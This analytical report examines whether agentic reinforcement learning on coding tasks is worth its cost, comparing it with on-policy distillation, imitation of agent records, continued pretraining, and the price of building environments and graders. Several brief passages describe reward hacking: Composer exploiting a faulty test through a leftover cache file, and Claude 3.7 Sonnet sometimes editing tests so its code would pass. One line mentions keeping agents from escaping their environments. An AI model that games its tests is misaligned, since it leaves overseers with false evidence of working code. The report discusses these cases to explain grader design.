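If agentic RL on code improved only coding, it would be a way to make coding products, not a route to general AI capability. Ord expected narrow gains from RL, and Zhai and colleagues found that training an agent to search did not change its performance in mathematics.

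Xiaomi obtained a more encouraging result with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes agentic RL in about 120,000 coding environments, most of them based on real bug reports from GitHub. As the model trained in more environments, its scores rose on two versions of SWE-bench, on other agentic tasks, and on non-agentic tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

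This is the best evidence in the published coding work that models learn general skills from acting. A coding agent has to form a guess, test it and revise it when the result is unexpected, and these habits could well help in mathematics. But Xiaomi doesn't compare this training with the same amount of reasoning RL or further pretraining. Reasoning RL can also improve a model on tests outside its training, so the transfer alone doesn't show that acting caused the improvement.

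Xiaomi's own procedure suggests that the transfer has limits. The company observes that improving one skill often makes another worse, so it trained a separate specialist model for each field and then had one model learn from all of them through on-policy distillation.

| Test | Before learning from specialists | Best specialist | How the specialist trained | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8% | 74.2% | RL | 73.4% |
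| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9% | 79.6% | RL | 80.3% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5% | 51.7% | SFT | 45.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3% | 93.9% | RL | 94.1% |

The model in the second column had learned from SFT, partly on answers by earlier specialists, so it already solved two thirds of the software problems before RL added about 6 points. For web research, Xiaomi had 150,000 tasks for training agents, yet the best specialist came from SFT and beat the starting model by 9 points. Agentic RL therefore helped in most of these fields but wasn't the best method in all of them.

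### Learning the parts before the whole

The strongest challenge to premise 5 in coding comes from Moonshot. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first taught a model the separate skills of software repair without letting it act as an agent. They used a fixed procedure called Agentless, in which an ordinary program controls each step. The program prompts the model to identify the file that contains the fault, then shows it the file and prompts it for a correction. It also prompts the model to write tests that should fail before the correction and pass afterwards.

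Yang and colleagues took a Qwen base model with 72 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, mostly derived from GitHub. They then used SFT on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, followed by RL on the correction step alone. For each problem, the model wrote an answer, a computer ran the tests, and the result was the reward. The model never saw what happened when the tests ran. This report classes that method as reasoning RL with a program as the judge, and a developer of tools could also use it.

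The resulting model, Kimi-Dev, solved 48.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one correction and one test for each. It solved 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and a program chose the correction with the best test results.

Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent by SFT on 5,016 records of another agent's work. It solved 48.6% of the tasks in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any agentic RL of its own. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, had reached 40.2% after training on the same records. DeepSWE, which is the same size as the smaller model, had reached 42.2% through agentic RL.

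The preparation reduced the number of records the model needed. With about 100 records, Kimi-Dev matched the best single-attempt score that the original Qwen model reached with all 5,016. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that had completed only the continued pretraining. It did worse with almost no records, but from 200 records on it learned about as efficiently as the full version, so most of the saving came from passive training.

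Continued pretraining reduces the number of agent records needed, but not the amount of computing. All 5,016 records come to about 400 million tokens, while the continued pretraining used more than 300 times as many. Preparing a model this way makes sense when agent records are scarce or when the same preparation serves many purposes, but it takes a lot of computing if the only benefit is not having to collect a few thousand records.

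Yang and colleagues also looked at where the better results came from. They stopped each agent after it had written its first correction but before it had tested it, and counted how many corrections would have passed. Over three runs of all 500 problems, the original Qwen model had 484 correct solutions at that point and Kimi-Dev had 605. Continuing to the end still helped both models, adding 94 for Qwen and 113 for Kimi-Dev, or roughly another fifth each. The preparation therefore improved the first correction far more than it improved the agent's ability to learn from test results and try again.

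Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against agentic training. The 5,016 records came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger agent that somebody had already paid to train. The continued pretraining also included 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with examples of reasoning and of agents at work, which the model went through four times, so this material made up about half the total. Kimi-Dev shows that a developer can skip agentic RL and still get an agent that is competent for its time, but it doesn't show that the field as a whole could do without training agents by letting them act.

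### Coding agents in late 2026

Since these experiments, coding agents have come to solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most of the experiments used. DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2% of it in January 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% (R&D World, 2026). Claude Fable 5 also solved 80.0% of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified are weaker evidence of coding skill than they seem, because the problems come from public repositories and models may have seen the solutions in pretraining. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorisation also makes it harder to compare the cost of different kinds of training, because a gain from memorised solutions would look like a gain in skill.

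Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 in November, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is harder, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*.

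Agents can also complete projects far larger than any benchmark task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program at the payments company Stripe, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In a later experiment, Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a simple operating system that starts up on a laptop.

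Company work that depends on unwritten rules and private code remains harder for agents. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private programs licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. In September, the best model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, though the test has only ten tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, tasks from its own staff's work, not all of them coding. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

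Such tasks are hard for the models, and hard to turn into training environments, because the rules are in people's heads and few tests check them. The gap between Fable's scores on public and private code is what one would expect if training works best where tests can grade the result, although models have also seen much more public code in pretraining.

### The missing comparison

These scores don't show which kind of training was the cheapest way to get them. To test this directly, a developer could train four copies of one base model on the same budget, using agentic RL for one, more pretraining with code for another, reasoning RL for a third and SFT on records of other agents for the fourth. The budget would have to include the environments, the trial runs and the computing for every attempt. The developer would then compare the copies on coding and on unrelated tasks, at the same cost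 per answer.

Laboratories rarely publish comparisons between agentic training and other uses of the same money. Cursor and Cognition each added RL to a fixed base model. Their results show that more RL helped, but not what the same money would have achieved if spent another way. Xiaomi measured the spread of skills but did not compare it with an equally expensive alternative. Moonshot compared several starting points for an agent, but the better ones had used far more compute. Scores for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models combine the effects of all their training and of the harness.

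Companies' spending choices are indirect evidence. Cursor had used several times as much compute for its own training as went into the base model. It then returned to pretraining, announcing in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* put the increase at ten to twenty times. The result was probably Grok 4.5, which Cursor called its most powerful model yet, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

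The choice fits the division of spending that Ord's estimates support, but Cursor had other reasons for it. Customers had objected to the Chinese base model, and the partnership gave Cursor access to one of the largest data centres in the world. Cursor also wanted a model that could do more than code, and a base trained mainly to write software would have been a poor starting point for that.

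## Is it cheaper to copy experience than to earn it?

Kimi-Dev became an agent by imitating 5,016 records of another company's agent at work. The records contained real experience, including failed commands and successful repairs, but Kimi-Dev's actions didn't influence any of it, so its training was passive. Reasoning models can be trained the same way. According to Thinking Machines, Qwen2.5-14B reached 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model scored ten points below R1 and needed no RL.

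These cases suggest an objection to the argument for agentic training. Perhaps only a system that acts can produce certain data, but anyone with a recording of that data can learn from it without acting. If copying costs much less than acting, then premise 5, that no half-measure secures the same improvement for less, is false for every developer who has someone to copy.

### Whose attempts, and how many corrections?

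Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, is older than chatbots. It was already an important tool in RL when Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared the many versions then in use. For language models, the main difference between the versions is who writes the text that the student trains on:

| | Who writes the attempts | What the student gets back |
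|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | A correction at every token |
| RL | The student | One score per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A correction at every token |

Off-policy distillation is SFT on a teacher's answers, so the student's errors can compound. RL gives the student little information about each attempt. On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with frequent corrections. Thinking Machines compares it to a chess coach who marks each of a novice's moves on a scale from "blunder" to "brilliant".

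### A grade for every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher writes nothing. The teacher model only processes the student's text and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token. Training then reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities. The usual measure of that difference is the reverse KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

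$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $x_{1..t}$ is everything up to the current position. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 50%. If the teacher also gives it 50%, the difference is zero. If the teacher gives it 1%, the difference is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it more than 50%, the difference is negative and training makes the token more likely. The measure is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's text, whereas SFT averages over the teacher's.

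Thinking Machines describes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of thought. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because the teacher also gave it a high probability after that reasoning. GRPO would have penalised every token in the response equally.

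The grading takes little compute because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one. The student doesn't have to finish its attempt, since each token gets its own grade. It can get good grades only by writing what the teacher would have written, including the teacher's mistakes, so it can't exploit a faulty test the way Composer did when it decoded a leftover cache file.

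Like RL, on-policy distillation can only adjust what the student already produces occasionally. Developers therefore usually start with off-policy distillation, which can introduce something new, and then switch to training on the student's own attempts.

### A tenth of the GPU-hours

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher model's answers, and used only math and programming problems.

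| | Starting model | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU-hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, RL cost about $36,000 and distillation $3,600. Distillation also raised the AIME 2024 score more, so it gained about 15 times as many points per GPU-hour.

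The report also gives pass@64. RL left it unchanged on both AIME exams, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other. Each exam has 30 problems, so each increase is one problem, which is too little to show that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve.

The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. Alibaba trained its two flagship models in four stages, two of them RL, and then used them to teach six smaller models. In the larger flagship, 170 steps of RL raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Alibaba hasn't said how many GPU-hours this took. If it took as many as R1-Zero's 101,000, a developer would have to train seven students like this one before the savings covered it. That calculation counts all of those hours against the students, although people also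 wanted the teacher for its own sake. Alibaba has kept the method, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for small models that also process images.

### What the replication adds

Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of the experiment. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 example solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and then compared two ways to gain another ten points. If the trend held, continuing with example solutions would take about 2 million in total. On-policy distillation took 150 steps, with four attempts at each of about 77,000 problems.

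| From 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | Student's computing (FLOPs) | Teacher's computing (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| More example solutions (estimated) | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ |

On-policy distillation is about 9 times cheaper than training the student on example solutions if those solutions are already published and the developer pays only for the student's training. It is about 30 times cheaper if the developer also has to pay to run the teacher that writes them.

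Both figures compare on-policy distillation with more imitation, although people sometimes quote them as savings over RL. Thinking Machines didn't run the RL. It used Alibaba's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours and estimated that training on 2 million examples would take about as much compute. On that estimate, copying a teacher's text took no less compute than RL for this last stretch of improvement. The large saving came from having the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

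A second experiment compared RL and copying using models of the same size. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the original base model. The copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than ten steps. It could also learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches, so copying took 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

Thinking Machines concludes that most of the computing in RL goes to search. The model tries small variations on its current strategy until one works better, then starts again from there. A model that copies a teacher can skip the intermediate strategies and learn only the last one, and which problems it trains on then hardly matters. In another test, a student model made 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, with the teacher grading each one, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME.

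### Copying agents

The comparison could come out differently for agents, because they need an environment, which mathematics doesn't, and their attempts are longer and more expensive. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with SFT alone. Their small team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, had 32 GPUs and chose SFT partly because RL for agents needed more people and infrastructure than they had.

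The teacher was an open model, GLM-4.5-Air. A program picked a function at random from a code repository and told the teacher, often wrongly, that a certain kind of bug was connected with it. The teacher explored the code and changed something. It then described the change, as an engineer might when asking colleagues to review it, and made a second attempt with only that description as a guide. The student, Qwen3-32B, trained on the records of these attempts.

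Most earlier methods ran tests to check that each recorded repair worked. Shen and colleagues only compared the code from the two attempts line by line, and even this check proved unnecessary with up to 7,400 records. Students learned as much from unchecked records as from those in which the second attempt fully reproduced the first. The researchers think the students were mainly learning how to navigate a repository and turn a request into an edit, which a failed repair also demonstrates. They expect correct code to matter more once a student has mastered these skills.

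The table compares SERA with two agents that other groups trained by RL from the same Qwen model. Scores are for SWE-bench Verified, and all costs assume $2 per GPU-hour:

| Method | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent (RL) | 39.4% | $9,202 |
| SERA with 3,000 records | 39.7% | $560 |
| DeepSWE (RL) | 42.2% | $18,360 |
| SERA with 7,400 records | 44.0% | $1,382 |

Shen and colleagues describe SERA as 26 times cheaper than RL, based on a curve fitted to their results that puts the cost of reaching 39.4% at $352. Based on their actual runs, SERA appears to be about 16 times cheaper than SkyRL-Agent and 13 times cheaper than DeepSWE, though the paper claims only 9.6 times for DeepSWE. The savings are large on any of these figures, which count the cost of running the teacher but not of training it.

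The advantage of copying is even clearer for a smaller student, which has fewer successes for RL to reinforce. An agent with 8 billion parameters solved 9.4% of the problems when trained by RL and 31.7% when trained by SERA.

Copying gets more expensive as the student's score approaches the teacher's. The fitted curve predicts that matching GLM-4.5-Air's 50.5% would cost about $19,000, 34 times as much as reaching 39.7%. This may be why copied text looks so much better here than in the mathematics experiment. Shen and colleagues measured the cheap early part of the curve, whereas Thinking Machines started with a student that had already imitated 400,000 solutions. Switching to a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, which scores 60.8%, helped only when there were more records, and the student got no higher than 49.5%.

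A student can catch up with its teacher on narrower work. Shen and colleagues trained one on 8,000 records from Django, a popular program for building websites. It solved 52.2% of the Django problems and the teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The cost was about $1,300.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) gets more out of each expert record by adding the student's own mistakes. At every step of the record, the student proposes four actions. The method discards any that are equivalent to the expert's, keeps the most likely of the rest and trains the student to prefer the expert's action to it. The method never carries out the student's action, so training needs no environment.

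Chen and Yuille tested this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a shop's simulated customers. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 21.7% of tasks after SFT, 40.0% after GRPO with full attempts in the environment, and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. The difference between the last two is too small to show which method is better. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, and a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. A GRPO step therefore took 8.5 times as long as an Agentic-DPO step, but the saving in total cost could be larger or smaller than that ratio suggests, because it leaves out the number of steps and the price of the expert's records.

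Agentic-DPO covers only situations that the expert reached, so it teaches the student to avoid mistakes but not how to recover from them. Chen and Yuille accept that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the expert's records may still need RL.

### When there is no better teacher

Shen and colleagues also say that RL may be the only way to improve the most capable models, since there is no stronger model for them to copy. Researchers have tried two ways around this.

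One option is to give the teacher better information instead of more ability. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both student and teacher, as SDPO does, but the teacher sees a correct solution to the mathematics problem instead of an error message. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, mainly because the student wrote at most 1,024 tokens per attempt instead of 16,384. The method needs a correct solution to each problem, so a leader can use it to learn what people already know but can't use it on problems that nobody has solved.

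Papers on self-distillation for training agents now appear about every two days. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten of these methods against plain GRPO under the same conditions. The tests used models of three sizes and four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text-based world. They took 132 training runs and 12,124 GPU-hours.

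Every other method beat GRPO on some of the twelve combinations of task and model size, but none beat it on all of them. GRPO averaged 49.7 across the twelve, and only two methods averaged higher, at 54.3 and 51.3. Methods that used more computing didn't reliably produce better agents.

The results also varied widely. With the smallest model, one method raised the success rate on household chores to 74%, compared with 28% for GRPO. On science experiments, the same method, GRPO and six others all scored 0.83, while the best method reached nearly 14. Zhong and colleagues evaluated each trained agent eight times but trained only one agent per combination, so some of the differences between methods may be luck. Their study is a good reason to distrust a new method's results on a few favourable tasks, but it provides little evidence about distillation from a stronger teacher, which it didn't test.

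The other way around the problem is to let a weaker model do the searching. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run RL on a small model, whose attempts take less compute, and transfer what it learned to a larger one. Ordinary distillation failed in their test. When they used it to teach a larger model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 from a small one that scored 51.3%, the larger model's score fell to about 50%.

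Their solution is to copy only the change that RL made in the small model. For each token the larger model considers, the reward is

$$r = \log \pi_{\text{after}} - \log \pi_{\text{before}},$$

where the two terms are the small model's probabilities after and before its RL. Suppose that RL raised the small model's chance of checking a result at some point from 2% to 8%, and that the larger model already checks 20% of the time. Ordinary distillation would pull the larger model down towards 8%. The new method gives checking a reward of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, so the larger model checks more often still. With this method, the model that had fallen to 50% rose to 63.1% instead.

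Unlike the other comparisons, this one can include the cost of training the teacher:

| Route to a better 7-billion-parameter model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| RL on the model itself | 10,240 |
| RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 5,120 |
| Transferring the change | 32 |

The second route combines the last two rows and gave better results after the same number of RL steps. When the developer runs both the search and the copying, the saving is about half, far less than the tenfold saving in Alibaba's comparison. If somebody else has already run the small model's RL, the second route takes 32 GPU-hours.

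A leader could use this method, because the student may be better than the teacher. But the evidence comes from mathematics and from models of at most 7 billion parameters. A small model can also pass on only the improvements it can find. Feng and colleagues got better results by training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer than on the first 6,000, probably because the small model becomes a poor guide later in a larger model's answer. This could be a serious problem for agents, whose attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers more cases and finds that the result depends on the trained model, its earlier version and the model that receives the change.

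### Who pays for the first run?

Imagine that a leader spends $100 million on RL, including the runs that fail, and reaches a new level of ability. Ten followers then copy the result. If copying costs a tenth as much, as in Alibaba's comparison, each follower spends $10 million. With R for the cost of RL, D for the cost of copying and n for the number of followers, the average cost per developer is

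$$\frac{R + nD}{n+1} = \frac{100 + 10 \times 10}{11} \approx \$18 \text{ million}.$$

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| The leader | $100 million |
| Each follower, if the leader gets nothing back | $10 million |
| Each follower, if the ten repay the leader's RL between them | $20 million |
| All eleven together | $200 million |
| All eleven together, if each did its own RL | $1,100 million |

Even if the followers repaid the leader in full, they would spend only a fifth of what their own RL would cost. The example makes copying look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that the copies are as good as the original. It also leaves out the cost of the base models, which all eleven need.

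The cheapest route therefore depends on whether a developer is leading or following. Copying is cheapest for a follower, so premise 5 is false for it. A company that builds only tools could be such a follower, provided that a model distilled from an agent still counts as a tool. The leader has no one to copy, so it has to choose between RL, more pretraining and partial substitutes such as RL on a smaller model. The field as a whole spends the least if one developer does the expensive search for each new level of capability and the others copy the result. If all eleven developers copied, none of them would surpass the best existing model.

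Leading developers also copy their own earlier models. Alibaba trained its small models to copy its large ones, and Xiaomi trained one model using several specialist models as teachers. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, which reduced its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised the score to 83% without repeating the RL that had produced the skill, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. A large developer can therefore use one expensive RL run to improve many models.

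A leader who sells access to a model can make the model harder to copy. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which anyone can compute for a model with published weights but not for one that only returns answers. Shen and colleagues add that companies with closed models often hide the full reasoning, which the team found essential for good training records. A follower then has to imitate whatever text it can get. By Thinking Machines' estimate, imitation would be no cheaper than RL for the last ten points on AIME, although SERA's results suggest that it would still be cheap for a follower who is far behind.

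### Own attempts, borrowed judgement

On-policy distillation is a form of copying, but it also supports half of the original argument. The student learned far more cheaply from grades on its own attempts than from the teacher's solutions, as the theory behind DAgger would suggest. The attempts also have to be recent. When Thinking Machines used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions. A likely reason is that the first few updates changed the model slightly, so it was then imitating text from a slightly different model.

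The other half of the argument is that the correction has to come from the consequences of acting. The evidence is against this, because the teacher's scores for each token were a cheaper guide than the result of the attempt. But relying on those scores limits what the student can learn, a problem Silver and Sutton described when they objected to experts judging actions that nobody has tried. If the student happens on a method better than the teacher's, the teacher will probably assign it a low probability, and the reverse KL will penalise it, whereas RL would reward it for working.

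On-policy distillation removes only part of the cost of having an agent act during training. When a student working on a software problem writes a command, an environment has to run it before the student can write the next one. The developer no longer needs a program to grade the outcome, and needs far fewer attempts, but still has to build that environment.

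## What do training environments and grading cost?

Agents generate their own attempts at tasks, but somebody has to supply the tasks, the software the agents act on and a way to grade the attempts. Kourabi and Patel point out that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, often by hand. If useful human text is running out, agentic training partly replaces it with tasks and environments that also take human labour to produce.

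### One coding task and one office task

The cheapest coding tasks come from faults that programmers have already fixed. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, turned such fixes into tasks automatically. It started with 450,000 proposed changes to programs on GitHub and kept those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and a computer ran the tests before and after the fix. This left 21,336 tasks, or about one in 21 of the proposed changes. Private code costs more, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups solely for their code.

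An office task has no such history to draw on. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better PowerPoint presentations. A data company builds an imitation of PowerPoint and hires consultants or designers to write a rubric, which lists what a good presentation should contain. The two bills look like this:

| | Fixing a bug | Making a presentation |
|---|---|---|
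| Software to act on | A copy of the repository, installed and working | A working imitation of PowerPoint |
| Task | A bug report from the project's history | A brief and source material that someone has to write |
| Grading | Tests that programmers wrote for the real fix | An expert's rubric, and a model that applies it to every attempt |
| Checking | Whether the tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones | Whether the imitation works and a high score means a good presentation |
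| Running | A separate copy for every attempt, and time for the tests | A separate copy for every attempt, and computing for the grading model |

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that an imitation of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful imitation of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. One imitation can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 imitation used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Writing and checking a task usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for very complex software work. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

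Using the environment costs money too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 18 steps per attempt at a software task. The agent waited about 6 seconds for a response at each step, and grading took another 41 seconds, for a total wait of about two and a half minutes per attempt. The chips were busy only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for mathematics with a Python tool. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) explains that engineers also have to keep thousands of copies of the environment running, recover from crashes and stop agents from escaping or overloading the machine.

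### Why pay $1,000 for a task?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that an expensive task is worth buying because training on it costs even more. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, this comes to

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

per task in one training run. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task would be a false economy.

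Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in high prices. They also used the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be much higher than a developer's own cost of running a model. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, which is above the usual range that Barber and Denain found. Elsewhere, Mechanize gives a reason for lower prices, which is that models learn so little from each environment during RL that developers want a very large number of cheaper ones.

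### Worlds, tasks or more attempts?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more environments, write more tasks for the ones it has, or let the model make more attempts at the same tasks. He and colleagues varied these one at a time while training models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They measured failure by $L = -\log p$, where p is the success rate on tasks outside the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter model doing mathematics and coding, they fitted

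$$L - L_\infty = \frac{a}{E^{0.41}} + \frac{b}{T^{0.26}} + \frac{c}{n^{0.11}},$$

leaving out a correction for how the terms interact. E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks and n the number of attempts at each task in each environment. $L_\infty$ is the failure that no amount of data removes, and a, b and c are constants. An "environment" here means the software without its tasks.

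In other fields, He and colleagues could separate new worlds, such as a different repository, app or website, from variants that change the tools or rules of the same world. A larger exponent means that the corresponding term shrinks faster:

| What the developer adds | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on its own term | Increase needed to halve that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | −26% | 5 times |
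| Variants of a world | 0.28 | −18% | 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | −16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | −7% | about 550 times |

A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of problems in repositories it had never seen. With the same amount of training on eight variants each of eight repositories, it solved 26.1%. Attempts, the only ingredient the agent supplies itself, ranked last in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field.

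To decide what to buy, He and colleagues wrote the total cost as

$$\frac{c_E}{\kappa_E}E + \frac{c_T}{\kappa_T}T + \frac{c_n}{\kappa_n}n + c_N N,$$

where N is the size of the model and each c is the price of one unit. The κ terms allow for artificial data being less useful than real data. When a model built the environments, each cost $4.10, compared with 18 cents for a task and 2 cents for an attempt. If half the environments were artificial, an artificial one was worth 0.71 of a real one, so the effective price was $4.10/0.71, or about $5.80.

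Including the cost of waiting, failed attempts and idle chips, He and colleagues estimate that an environment costs between $2.90 and $11.80, depending on the field. They calculate that once environments cost more than roughly $40 each, the next dollar is better spent elsewhere. They apply the same limit to new worlds and think a repository with working tests probably costs more than that.

In a final test, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 51.3% of the time with the best division of the budget, compared with 42.9% when nearly all the money went to attempts.

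The $40 limit depends on what else the developer could buy, and the tasks in Barber and Denain's interviews cost more than a thousand times as much as the tasks in this study. The limit therefore doesn't show that a $20,000 website is a bad purchase. Some of the study's prices are also hard to reconcile. Its basic unit of computing costs about $12.50, so a $4.10 environment should count as about a third of a unit, but the cost model enters it as 0.03. He et al. claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, and the evidence for that is much better than the evidence for the $40 limit.

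### When the grader is wrong

Patel and Kourabi give two more examples of reward hacking, which Cursor had to watch for while training Composer. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the block upside down instead. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its program would pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

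When a grader has a loophole, the developer pays for attempts that teach the model to cheat, then pays people to find the fault, repair the grader and perhaps repeat the training. Patel and Kourabi note that engineers often discover a loophole only after the model has found it.

Graders also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 software repair tasks used for training. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix. Coding agents then wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. When two of the researchers checked 45 of these verdicts without seeing the models' reasons, both agreed with 33.

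One bug report requested a warning when users called a function in an outdated way, but it didn't give the wording. The hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four of the others failed only because of the wording. GRPO therefore trained the model to guess or remember a sentence instead of fixing the program.

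Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set, and tested it on unfamiliar repositories:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without those the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks of the same difficulty as the originals | 62.6% | 56.2% |

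The model gained an average of 3.9 points on the two tests from the audited tasks and 1.4 from the originals, with the same number of attempts. Removing tasks that the model never solves, the usual cheap remedy, didn't help on average because such tasks produce almost no learning anyway. The harmful tasks are flawed ones that the model sometimes passes, which supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

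The tests also accepted wrong repairs, which made up at least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed on audited tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong repairs made no detectable difference to the trained model, so stricter grading isn't always worth its cost.

Each training run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, which would cost about $340 to $800 at $2 per hour. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the coding agents' work. For the 2,265 tasks that entered the audit, this comes to nearly $3,000, four to nine times the cost of one run. A small team might reasonably skip the audit unless it could reuse the tasks. But for a developer that spends $480 on computing for each task, as Erdil and colleagues assume, an audit costing a few dollars per task would add little to the total.

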